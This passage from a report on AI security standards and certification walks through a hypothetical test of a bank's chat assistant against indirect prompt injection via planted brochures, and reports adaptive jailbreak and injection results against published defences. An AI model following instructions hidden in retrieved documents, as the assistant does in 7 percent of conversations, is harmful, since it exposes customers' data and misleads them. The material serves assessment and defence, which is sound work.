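SAFE-AI also supplies interview questions for each control, with model answers. For AC-6, the assessor asks what stops a chat plugin from accessing sensitive information, and for AU-6, what records the plugin generates. The model answers are sentences with blanks to fill in, and they include no standard for judging whether a completed answer is good enough.

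The questions also need checking before use. For example, AC-7 is about failed login attempts, but two of its questions are about how many sessions a user can have at once and when the system disconnects inactive users. An assessor could ask all the questions without learning how many wrong passwords the bank allows.

For a rented model, the bank and its supplier usually share responsibility for a control. Kressel and colleagues call these hybrid controls and recommend recording which part each side covers. For example, the supplier might log every request to the model while the bank logs what the account tool does. If each assumed the other kept both logs, both might be missing.

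The US Department of Defense has its own tailoring guide, DoD (2025), which is also guidance. For each stage of a system's life, it links threats from MITRE's ATLAS to broad protections and then lists controls. The list for design and acquisition has 15 entries, while the one for development has well over a hundred and covers model poisoning, unauthorised access, faulty configuration and the theft of training data together. The guide is a thorough starting point for a whole system, but SAFE-AI is more helpful to a tester who wants to know which controls protect against poisoning in particular.

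The guide is more useful on what happens after a test. If a scan produces a "high" or "critical" finding, administrators must fix the underlying system, and the AI team must then retest the model in case the repair has affected it. If the administrators can't fix the problem before deployment, the official responsible can either refuse to authorise the system or authorise it with a written justification that names the remaining risks and sets out a plan for dealing with them.

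Assessments may become more formal. According to Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity solicits public comment*, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 gave the Pentagon new instructions on a security framework for the AI it buys.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is working on its own link between attacks and controls, in the form of overlays. An overlay adapts the control catalogue to a particular situation. In an outline from January, NIST (2026) described the method:

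1. Match the attacks in NIST AI 100-2 with controls.
2. Mark the controls that an organisation should already have.
3. Adapt the selected controls to the way the organisation uses AI.

The outline assumes that the system has a moderate impact level and that the organisation has already put in place the standard controls for that level. This would suit the bank's assistant, which was rated moderate under the American method. Each entry would cite the identifiers of the attacks it addresses, so a tester could look up an attack and find the controls for it.

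None of this is ready to use. NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. But as of its last update on 20 October 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), has only a concept paper and the January outline. The outline covers predictive AI, with examples such as screening job applications. It could give the bank ideas for its card checker, but the overlay for assistants based on language models is due later in the series.

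The project's name has also changed, which makes it harder to find. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The overlays are now called COSIS instead of COSAiS, but they cover the same kinds of system as before.

The list of attacks that the overlays draw on is changing too. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to AI 100-2, SP 2400-102, which focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. Comments are open until 18 December. The 2025 edition of AI 100-2 remains the latest final version until NIST finishes the draft, and a checklist should state which edition its identifiers come from.

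### One hidden instruction, from list to finding

The bank can already follow the whole path by combining these documents. The test and its results below are invented.

**The attack.** The assessor starts from indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, in the form of the planted brochure.

The assessor uses SAFE-AI's list to identify the six controls and chooses four to test first: SI-10, CM-5, AC-6 and AU-6. The rule that stops the account tool from answering questions about other customers is hard to classify. It limits what the assistant can reach, which fits AC-6. It also enforces a permission, which is the subject of AC-3, but SAFE-AI lists AC-3 only for *direct* prompt injection. The assessor tests the rule under AC-6 and notes the overlap.

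In the interview, the assessor asks the bank's IT department what stops the assistant from reading sensitive information. The department answers that the account tool rejects every request about a customer who isn't logged in. The answer is honest and fits the model answer well, so an assessor who relied on interviews alone would probably stop there.

The testers use a copy of the assistant with made-up customers, including a Ms Brandt. They write ten brochures, each with a differently worded hidden order to fetch her balance, and try to upload them. The bank's filter stops three, which the testers then put into the store by hand to find out whether the later protections would work if the filter failed.

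They then log in as another customer and ask 20 ordinary loan questions for each brochure, 200 in all. For comparison, they ask the same questions with clean brochures. The assistant requests Ms Brandt's balance in 14 of the 200 conversations with planted brochures (7 percent) and in none of those with clean ones. The account tool refuses all 14 requests.

That is good news, but the conversations tested the tool's rule only 14 times, always with the same kind of request. The testers therefore also send 60 requests straight to the tool, without the model. The tool refuses the 20 that concern a stranger's account and the 20 with a missing or garbled customer number. The last 20 come from a customer who has a joint account with Ms Brandt, and each time the tool returns the balance of Ms Brandt's private account. Whoever programmed it had treated the two holders of a joint account as one customer.

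For each request, the testers record the time, the logged-in customer, the account requested and the tool's reply. They also save the brochures, the passages the search program retrieved, and the versions of the model and system prompt. Without these records, the bank couldn't tell whether a later improvement came from its fix or from a new model the supplier had installed.

**The findings.**

| Control | Test | Evidence | Finding |
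|---|---|---|---|
| SI-10 | Upload ten planted brochures | Upload log shows three refusals | Weak, since seven got through |
| CM-5 | Try to add a document from an account without permission | Upload log shows a refusal | Met |
| AC-6 | Request other customers' balances | Tool log shows 20 replies with a private balance | Not met for joint accounts |
| AU-6 | See whether staff notice the refused requests | The log is complete, but nobody opened it in two weeks | Not met |

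The AU-6 finding is easy to miss because the log itself was fine, but the control covers the review of records. In a real attack, the 14 refused requests would have been the bank's best warning that someone had planted a brochure.

The bank corrects the rule for joint accounts. The testers repeat the 60 direct requests, which the tool now refuses. They then repeat all 200 conversations to check that customers can still see their own balances and the accounts they share. The bank also makes one employee responsible for reading the log every morning.

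The model still follows injected prompts about 7 percent of the time. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that controls have a limited effect here, because these prompts can come from any source outside the bank's control. The account tool now protects the balances, but it can't stop a hidden instruction from making the assistant quote a false interest rate. Someone with the authority must decide whether the bank can accept this risk or should have an employee check the rates before customers see them.

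## What a passed test shows and what it misses

After the bank repaired its account tool, the tool refused all 60 of the testers' direct requests. It passed, but the test covered only the kinds of request the testers thought of. National standards with numerical pass marks have similar limits. The clearest example is GB/T 45654-2025, China's standard for generative AI services, because it gives both the pass marks and the number of samples to test.

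### The pass marks in China's standard

The figures below come from CSET's translation of the final text.

| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random, with no set size | At most 5% harmful content |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
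| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's output, by hand | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's output, by software | At least 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
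| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused |

The main text sets limits only for data sources and output. The other pass marks and the sample sizes are in an appendix "for reference", so an assessor could presumably use a different sample and still claim to follow the standard.

A model that refused every question would pass the first refusal test and fail the second. The second test's question bank includes harmless questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

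### Harmful content and attacks

These marks mostly measure harmful content. The question bank must cover all 31 kinds of risk in the standard, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 kinds that concern political and social values or discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the others. Only three kinds concern confidential information: trade secrets, privacy and personal data. A question about one of these might reveal a leak, but the procedure doesn't require the assessor to try hard to cause one.

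The 90 percent mark also applies to the model's output before any filter or other program has processed it. For the bank's assistant, the test would therefore not cover the account tool and its access rule, which do most to protect the balances.

The standard covers attacks, but the assessor checks those requirements by reviewing documentation. For backdoors, the assessor looks for a documented detection method and records showing that the provider has used it. A provider with a poor detector would pass this check if it had those records. For prompt injection and data theft, the assessor looks for a monitoring system, a way to detect malicious inputs, and logs.

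The check of training data would also be unlikely to find poisoning. By Vassilev's figure, an attack can succeed by poisoning about 0.001 percent of the data. At that rate, a random sample of 4,000 items has about a 4 percent chance (1 − 0.99999⁴⁰⁰⁰) of including any poisoned item. The software check covers far more data, but it looks for harmful words and topics, and a photo of a forged identity card with a green dot and the label "genuine" contains neither.

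### How much a sample can prove

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to exactly 900 of 1,000 questions drawn at random from a very large pool. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the measured pass rate and *n* the number of questions. Here this gives 0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.09/1,000), or 90 percent plus or minus 1.9 points. The model's true rate on questions like these is probably between 88 and 92 percent.

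Luck can decide whether a model near the pass mark passes. A model with a true rate of 89 percent should fail, but it has about a 17 percent chance of passing on a single draw of 1,000 questions. If the provider could test it four times, each with newly drawn questions, the model's chance of passing at least once would be slightly better than even. A test report should therefore list every attempt.

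The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the questions, not for the difference between the question bank and what people ask, which could be much larger. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) points out that the same model can answer the same question differently depending on its settings, chance and the earlier conversation. The Chinese appendix doesn't specify how many times to ask each question.

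For security, rare failures matter more than the average result. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get a balance out of an assistant that has no access rule, and none succeeds. The assistant's true failure rate could be zero, but if it were *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean results would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the testers therefore can't rule out a failure rate below about 0.3 percent.

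At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can try as often as the testers did therefore has a good chance of finding the largest weakness that the testers could have missed.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate that remains plausible | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
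|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

A thousand attempts is only 2 percent of the 50,000 requests a day that the bank pays for. Limiting how many questions each customer can ask would help, because the bank can control the number of attempts but can only estimate the failure rate.

The table doesn't apply to the account tool, an ordinary program that gives the same reply to the same request. Its fault with joint accounts appeared in 20 out of 20 tries, but sending the other 40 requests a thousand times each would never have revealed it. To learn more about such a program, testers need new kinds of request.

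The formula doesn't fully apply to the model either, because real attempts are rarely independent. It overestimates how much someone gains by repeating a prompt the model has already refused, and underestimates how much they gain by learning from each refusal.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses attacks written before anyone has seen the defence, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. Fixed tests therefore tend to make defences look stronger than they are.

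A defence that passes its developers' tests can still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. The researchers used considerable resources, so the results apply to a strong attacker rather than an average one.

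Fixed tests can also rank defences wrongly. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared several defences on the same 300 cases, first with fixed prompts and then with an adaptive attacker. The table shows the results for two of these defences on one of Meta's Llama models.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
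|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder, which adds a reminder to behave responsibly | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting, which marks part of the prompt as data and not instructions | 7.0% | 31.3% |

A bank that relied on the fixed test would see no meaningful difference between the two, and might choose spotlighting for its slightly lower figure. That choice would let through almost twice as many attacks if the attacker adapts.

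The same researchers' own defence, in which the model also reviews its output, shows that a result for one model is a poor guide to another. Under adaptive attack, the attackers' success rate rose by 7.7 percentage points on the Llama model and by 35.3 points on a Qwen model, from 9.7 to 45.0 percent. If the bank's supplier replaced the model behind the assistant, the bank would have to test its defences again, even if it had changed nothing itself.

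Adaptive tests have problems too, and the first is the resources they require. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used 420 cases for fixed attacks but only 40 for adaptive ones, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources. Defences that had done well in the fixed test let through up to 50 percent of the adaptive attacks, but with only 40 cases, that figure has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The researchers also picked the 40 from cases they already knew to be vulnerable, which probably exaggerates the gap between the two tests.

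A weak adaptive attacker's failure is also poor evidence that a defence is secure. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, sometimes had a lower success rate than a simple fixed command, mostly against poor defences, where a blunt order worked better than a subtle one. *AutoDojo* warns that an attacker with more time or information might still succeed where its limited search failed. A report of no successful adaptive attacks therefore means little unless it also states how long the testers tried and what they knew.

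### A protected algorithm that leaked

A test can also miss a weakness because it measures the wrong property. This happened in Russia with an algorithm meant to become a national standard.

Omsk State Technical University developed the draft in 2022 under TC 164, the Russian AI committee. It describes a way to train a small neural network to recognise one person, for example by face, from a few samples. A phone could store the trained network and use it offline. The design is supposed to prevent anyone who obtains the network from learning about the data used to train it.

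Marshalko, Romanenkov and Trufanova (2023), in *Security Analysis of the Draft National Standard*, found that it doesn't. Training sets three thresholds for each artificial neuron, and the phone has to store them. The researchers suspected that two networks trained on the same person would have similar thresholds. Someone who found a lost phone could then train new networks on photos of possible owners, perhaps from social media, and see whose thresholds came closest to the stored ones. This is a form of membership inference, although it identifies the person rather than a particular photo.

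The test used three networks, the first trained on data from the "owner", the second on new data from the same person and the third on data from somebody else. The attack picked the right person if the second network was closer to the first than the third was for more than half of the 128 neurons. Across ten experiments of 50 runs each, it was right in 45 to 50 runs per experiment and 481 of 500 overall. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

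The experiment used only synthetic data, drawn from the bell-shaped distributions that the draft requires, and the attack had to distinguish between only two candidates. Real photos of thousands of possible owners could be much harder to tell apart.

Alexey Sulavko, who leads the work in Omsk, replied in 2024 at the Russian Federation's RusCrypto conference and called the conclusions premature. Sulavko made three objections:

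- The attack assumes that the attacker already has data from the right person.
- Similar thresholds don't prove that two networks give similar outputs, and the researchers ignored the networks' weights.
- The number of neurons in the experiment was unclear.

The first objection is true but not very damaging, since membership inference always starts from a candidate. The second would matter if the attacker wanted to build a working copy of the network, but identifying the owner only requires the thresholds to differ between people, and in the experiment they did. The third is resolved in the published article, which gives the number as 128.

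Ordinary performance tests would not have settled the dispute. Sulavko reported an error rate of about 0.02 percent for the algorithm when it recognised people by the echo in their ear canals, but a network that accurate can still reveal whose ear it was trained on.

The draft has not become a standard. In conference slides from 2026, Sukharev and Marshalko still call it an unnumbered draft for the Russian Federation. They also describe a second attack, which alters a stranger's data until the network treats the stranger almost like the owner. The network turns each input into a 256-bit key. In their example, the stranger's key differed from the owner's in 94 bits before the attack and in 3 bits after it. The attacker needs full access to the network and a picture of the owner. Sukharev and Marshalko concluded that the algorithm doesn't fully have the security properties its developers claim,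 and suggested making the connections between its neurons more complicated.

Marshalko, an expert on the national cryptography committee, TC 26, was involved in all these attacks, so an independent team should repeat them. The episode also supports publishing drafts, because the criticism came before anyone had to rely on the standard. But in an older Russian series on biometric recognition, GOST R 52633, the standard on training such networks had been out since 2011 when *On the security of a neural network-based biometric authentication scheme* (Marshalko, 2014) showed that the stored weights contained all the information about the user's biometric data and secret key. A product could have had this flaw because it followed the standard exactly.

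### Reviews of the documents themselves

The Russian researchers attacked an algorithm, which can be tested for leaks. Most national documents instead contain recommendations, whose quality is harder to measure.

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) reports a line-by-line review of three voluntary documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the ICO (the UK's data protection regulator), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers looked for passages that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. They found 136, with 78 in ALTAI, 30 in the toolkit and 28 in the NIST framework. In one typical case, the toolkit suggests that organisations map how data move through their systems but doesn't require it.

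The researchers mostly agreed on what counted as a concern, with an agreement score between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect. They then scored the risk of each concern by multiplying its probability (1 to 5) by its severity (1 to 4).

The best-known results are that the NIST framework leaves 69.23 percent of the identified risks unaddressed and the British toolkit 80 percent of its high-risk concerns. These figures only restate the researchers' ratings, because the paper's formula counts a concern as "unaddressed" if they rated it high or extremely high. The percentages also don't match the paper's table, which gives 17 of 28 concerns for NIST (61 percent) and 19 of 30 for the toolkit (63 percent), and no whole number out of 28 makes 69.23 percent. The chapter on ALTAI describes 28 concerns, split exactly like NIST's, but the table lists 78.

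Four industry experts each spent about an hour checking only a selection of the findings. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, the subjectivity of the ratings and the possibility that they overlooked concerns. They say the British and European documents were never meant as security standards, but object that organisations use them that way. The study is useful as a list of vague passages that drafters could improve, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often a system that follows these documents would be broken into.

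The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, Amazon, IBM and Cisco, reviewed documents from NIST, CISA, MITRE, OWASP, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It found that organisations following NIST's guidance understand their risks but often struggle to reduce them, and that MITRE's ATLAS describes attacks without giving matching defences. It viewed OWASP's top ten list for language models more favourably, which covers less but gives developers steps they can take immediately.

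A table in an early draft of CoSAI's review lists gaps that recur across the documents. One is how to establish a model's normal behaviour and detect when it changes. This matters for testing because a test passed in March is weak evidence about a model whose behaviour changed in June.

The review relies on expert judgement and contains no measurements. Some of its contributors work for companies that sell the security products it says businesses urgently need, and Amazon's staff helped to review Amazon's own framework. Still, NIST's unfinished control overlays support the review's main criticism, that the documents are better at naming risks than at explaining what to do about them.

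### What fixed tests are good for

Drafters of standards can reply that a fixed test is meant to set a minimum level and make results comparable, not to prove that a system can withstand a determined attacker. The introduction to GB/T 45654-2025 refers to "safety baselines", and the title of ETSI's European standard includes the word "baseline". A supplier that advertises a pass as proof of security is claiming more for the test than its drafters did.

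This reply is largely right. A model that fails against well-known attacks is certainly weak, and a fixed test can show this with little effort. The bank can also repeat the test after every update to see if something has got worse. An adaptive test is less suited to this, because the result might change just because the testers had a better idea. CoSAI itself wants standardised robustness tests and shared baselines, and considers the lack of them part of the problem.

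Results are comparable only if everyone takes the same test. The Chinese standard specifies the size and coverage of the question bank but not the questions, so if one provider scores 93 percent and another 91, the difference could come entirely from their questions. The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve their models during training. A provider that drew its final test from the same bank would partly be measuring how well the model had memorized the answers. The appendix calls for monthly updates to the bank, which helps if the added questions differ in substance from the old ones.

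It would make sense for the bank to run a fixed set of attacks on every new version and pay for an adaptive test before the launch and after major changes. The report on the adaptive test should be specific, for example: "Two testers who knew the system prompt made 3,000 attempts over five days and obtained no account balances." A manager can then judge whether a real attacker would keep trying for longer.

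### Do the standards reduce incidents?

No study appears to show that organisations that follow these standards have fewer security incidents with AI. Madhavan and colleagues describe the belief that compliance ensures protection as not fully tested. They illustrate their concerns with real incidents, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but Tay failed in 2016, years before any of the three documents existed. Such cases can't show whether following the documents would have helped.

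It is hard to measure whether these standards reduce incidents, partly because they are new. GB/T 45654-2025 has been in force for little more than a year. A fair comparison between companies is also difficult. Companies that adopt a voluntary standard early are probably already more careful than others, so they might have fewer incidents even if the standard did nothing. They may also keep better logs and so discover and report more incidents, which would make the standard look harmful.

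Serious incidents are also so rare that a study of whether a standard reduces them would have to be very large. Suppose 2 percent of companies had one each year and a standard cut this to 1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference within a year, researchers would need about 2,300 companies that follow the standard and as many that don't, all willing to report honestly. Running the same adaptive tests on fewer companies before and after they adopt a standard would be more practical. Researchers wouldn't have to wait for incidents to happen, though they would be measuring resistance to attack and not the number of incidents.

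## Certification: who checks and what a certificate covers

After its repairs, the bank can show customers a test report, but they cannot tell how thorough the testing was, so someone else may have to vouch for the result. Conformity assessment is any procedure that checks whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. How much an assessment proves depends on who carries it out and what they examine.

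### Who does the checking

In a self-declaration, a supplier checks its own work and signs a statement. Larch, the invented supplier of the bank's model, could declare that it follows ETSI's European baseline without showing anyone the evidence. Self-declaration is cheap and quick. Larch knows its model better than any outsider does, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result.

A customer or a regulator can do the checking instead. Only two of the 14 factors that the Bank of Russia suggests for judging AI suppliers involve certificates. A customer can ask about its own use of the product, such as whether the supplier keeps one bank's logs separate from another's. But if Larch had 300 customers, it might have to answer 300 questionnaires, and a small bank has little power to demand access to a large supplier's training data.

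In certification, an independent body checks the system and issues a certificate that every customer can use. This saves a lot of repeated work, but the certificate covers only what the certifier checked, which may not be what a particular customer, such as a bank, needs to know.

### Four kinds of certificate

Suppose the bank collects these four certificates for its assistant:

| What the certifier examined | Example | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
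|---|---|---|---|
| A product | The program that checks the hashes of documents | This version has the security functions its maker listed | The account tool, which nobody submitted |
| A management system | Larch's procedures for developing AI | Larch assesses risks and follows up problems | The current model may contain a backdoor |
| A service provider | The company that tests the assistant | The company has suitable staff, tools and procedures | Its testers may not think of joint accounts |
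| A person | One of the testers | The tester passed an exam | The tester may have had only two days |

Even if all four certificates are genuine, the account tool could still show a customer the private balance of a joint account holder, because the bank wrote that tool itself and none of the certifiers checked it.

Product certificates can also be narrower than buyers expect. Under the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating IT products, the maker states which functions it wants evaluated and which threats they should resist. A laboratory then checks the product against that statement. A firewall could earn a certificate for blocking network attacks even if nobody tested whether a hidden instruction could get past it. The edition of the criteria also matters, because certifiers under EUCC, the EU certification scheme based on them, may still use older versions until the end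 of 2027 (EUR-Lex, 2025).

Several certificates for one product don't establish its total defect rate. Vladimir Los of the Russian State University for the Humanities gave an example in slides from 2026. Out of 10,000 answers from a model, 550 have one kind of defect and 500 have another, with 50 answers in both groups. That makes 550 + 500 − 50 = 1,000 defective answers, or 10 percent. If two certifiers each checked for one kind of defect and allowed a rate of up to 6 percent, the model would pass both checks. A buyer who saw only the two separate rates would know that the total was between 5.5 and 10.5 percent.

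### China: registered services and qualified testers

China registers generative AI services rather than certifying them. Providers whose services can shape public opinion have to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025 and added 48 services in March 2026, according to China Briefing.

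GB/T 45654-2025, which sets the pass marks, is voluntary, but regulators often use recommended standards as a benchmark for compliance with binding laws. A provider could try to show in some other way that its service is safe, but it would have to convince officials who are used to the standard's pass marks. Those marks mostly concern harmful content, so a customer learns little from a registration about whether an outsider could steal an account balance.

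The state evaluation centre, CNITSEC, assesses the companies that do security work. In June 2026 it published a guide for those that want a qualification as providers of AI security services. The firm that attacks the bank's assistant could apply for one. It would need:

- at least four full-time registered security professionals;
- experience with AI security, and no project in the past two years that failed its final acceptance check;
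- the ability to carry out 12 kinds of task, which cover models, data, the environment they run in, and applications;
- six further abilities in running projects, such as managing risks and coordinating suppliers.

CNITSEC reads the applicant's documents, interviews staff and watches them use their tools. It uses current national and industry standards as a reference for the technical part. A panel of experts then reviews the conclusion. The guide doesn't include a test that gives applicants a model with planted weaknesses and counts how many they find, which would probably be the most revealing check.

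The qualification has five levels, and the guide covers only the lowest, "basic execution". A bank should therefore ask a testing company for its level as well as its certificate. The certificate means that CNITSEC has examined the testing company, not the assistant.

### Russia: Order 117 and certified tools

Russia's main rules for protecting government information systems are in FSTEC's Order 117, which replaced a 2013 order on 1 March 2026, as ibtrans.ru (2026) reported. They cover the systems of state bodies, state enterprises and state institutions, as well as municipal systems. The order would therefore apply to an assistant used in a ministry, but normally not to the same assistant in a private bank.

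Two paragraphs concern AI. Paragraph 60 sets out what operators must protect. Paragraph 61, according to Basharin's slides on the Russian Federation's testing method, covers statistical criteria and how to respond to unreliable answers. For a ministry's chatbot, this could mean deciding in advance what share of wrong answers is tolerable and what staff should do if the chatbot exceeds it.

The order does not list all the protections. The full list is in FSTEC's *The Composition and Content of Measures and Measures to Protect Information* (2026), a method document from April. Korotkova and Selifanov (2026), who compared the old and new orders, counted 96 measures and 18 broader activities in the method document.

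To carry out these measures, operators need certified security tools, such as firewalls. A manufacturer applies for a certificate, an accredited laboratory tests the tool, and FSTEC decides whether to certify it. In May 2026, FSTEC's register contained 1,919 tools. But FSTEC has only 13 types of requirement for what tools must do. Korotkova and Selifanov found that these leave out several important kinds of tool, including those for logging users in and for finding vulnerabilities.

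FSTEC certifies such tools only for a "trust level", which doesn't show how well they perform their function. If a filter for hidden instructions had this type of certificate, the buyer still wouldn't know whether it stops three or nine out of ten planted brochures. The numbering can also mislead, because a lower FSTEC level is better, whereas level 5 is the best on CNITSEC's scale. The most sensitive government systems need tools of FSTEC trust level 4, and the least sensitive need level 6.

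In a 2025 conference talk, Lidia Vitkova said that 20 to 50 percent of security tools now contain AI, and pointed out that the field has no generally accepted metrics for it. Order 117 also permits "trusted" AI technologies in security monitoring, but Los noted that there is no register of them for agencies to choose from.

The rules will probably become more detailed. On 24 August 2026 Russia's regulator published draft amendments, planned for 1 March 2027. Operators would have to place AI models in a separate part of the network, require stronger logins there and record what users do. Where a model handles restricted information or performs an important function, they would also have to filter inputs and outputs, set request quotas and limit what the model can do. They would have to control agents' access rights and prevent unauthorised effects on other parts of the system. A software vendor's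 technical director told the trade publication ComNews that logging the content of queries and answers could raise the price of security products by up to 15 or 20 percent.

Under the draft, the operator's internal rules determine the protections for services from outside contractors. Two ministries that rent the same model could therefore require very different protections from its supplier.

FSTEC's July draft on personal data would affect banks directly, since it covers everyone who processes such data. Russia has more than 2.6 million registered personal data operators. According to SecurityLab's *Дайджест ИБ-регулирования. Июль–сентябрь 2026* (2026), they would have to assess the maturity of their security before they start processing, then every three years, and after any incident. Contractors would have to provide the level of protection the customer sets, and the customer could check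 them. FSTEC had hoped the order would take effect on 1 September, but in early October it was still a draft.

### The European Union: mostly self-assessment

It would be natural to assume that a high-risk AI system in the EU needs an outside inspection. For most of the uses listed in the AI Act, it doesn't. If the bank used its assistant to estimate who could repay a loan, it would carry out the conformity assessment itself:

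1. Check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. Compare the technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.
3. Check that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system match the documentation.
4. Sign an EU declaration of conformity, add the CE marking and register the system.

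Authorities can ask for the documents later, and the bank is liable for what it signed, but no one outside the bank is required to test whether a planted brochure can change an estimate.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems on the list. Their providers must have them checked by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised, unless they have fully applied harmonised standards. AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, goes through the check that the product law already requires, which often involves a notified body too.

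Harmonised standards also help other providers, because a system that follows them is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements they cover. An authority can still show that the system fails, but the provider doesn't have to justify every technical choice from first principles. The presumption is limited to what the standard covers, so following a standard on risk management wouldn't establish that the system is secure. A certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme can also give a presumption of conformity with the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as it covers them.

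Lawmakers postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the standards on which the presumption depends. It also allows a bank to start scoring borrowers with AI in early 2027 without any conformity assessment under the Act.

### Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. Certificates are issued by separate certification bodies, not by ISO, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for those bodies. Russia has adopted the management standard as GOST R ISO/IEC 42001-2024, which *AI Cybersecurity. P. 3* (Rakhmetov, 2026) lists among the standards in force there.

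An auditor who visited Larch would read its policies, interview staff and sample its records. For example, the auditor might ask for the risk assessment Larch made before releasing its latest model, and check that somebody acted on the results. The auditor wouldn't attack the model. Larch could pass even if the model sometimes obeys hidden instructions, as long as Larch had recorded that risk and an authorized manager had accepted it.

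A buyer should read the scope of the certificate first. The applicant chooses which parts of the organisation to include, so Larch could have a certificate that covers its consulting department but not the team that trains models. The applicant also decides which of the standard's suggested controls apply, and has to give reasons for leaving out the others. The bank should ask for the list of these controls and reasons as well as the certificate, because the list is more informative.

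Still, the certificate has some value. A company that records who changed what is more likely to notice a backdoor, and the bank will get an answer sooner after an incident if Larch has already named someone to give it. These are good reasons to prefer a certified supplier over an otherwise identical one, but the certificate doesn't replace a test.

### Checking conformity with ETSI's baseline

EN 304 223 contains 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to retirement. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as suited to supporting the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions and mentions a guide with worked examples, including a company's customer chatbot, but does not mention a certificate.

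A certificate would need an agreed way of checking, or two assessors could disagree on something as basic as whether an inventory is comprehensive. ETSI's document for this purpose, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

ETSI already has a security baseline for connected consumer devices, such as cameras and door locks, and a separate specification for testing products against it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* reports that the German cybersecurity agency BSI says the specification makes test results comparable. AI systems will be harder to assess, because an assessor can see in a minute whether a camera comes with the password "admin" but needs many attempts to estimate how often a model follows a hidden instruction.

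Until there is an agreed assessment method, a supplier's claim to conform to ETSI EN 304 223 is a self-declaration or one assessor's opinion. Such a claim also doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue has "None" under directives and regulations, and the European committees are drafting a different cybersecurity standard for the Act, prEN 18282.

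### When the system changes

A certifier examines a system at one moment, and the supplier may replace the model a few weeks later. Most schemes deal with this by setting a date for the next check, an event that triggers one, or both:

| Scheme | Regular check | Event that triggers a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Order 117, security score | Every six months | – |
| Order 117, maturity of processes | Every two years | – |
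| Order 117, control of the level of protection | Every three years | An incident |
| CNITSEC qualification | Renewal, with fees that cover three years | – |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Usually a yearly audit, with full renewal after three years | Major changes in the organisation |
| EU AI Act | Certificates from notified bodies last four or five years at most | A substantial modification |

If Larch installed a new model every six weeks, it would install about four versions between one Russian security score and the next, and 26 during a three-year certificate. These intervals were probably reasonable for older software, but they are long for a rented language model.

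Events make better triggers if they are well defined. Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore describe future changes in advance, such as monthly retraining on new loan data, and make them without a new assessment. This is practical, but a provider could describe its plans so broadly that almost nothing would count as unplanned.

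Security often depends on quick repairs, and a rule that discourages them would make customers less safe. Tying a certificate to one exact version could have this effect, although some people prefer it because only that version was tested. Suppose a retest takes eight weeks and Larch learns of an easy new jailbreak. Larch could fix the model and lose its certificate for two months, or keep the certificate and leave the weakness in place.

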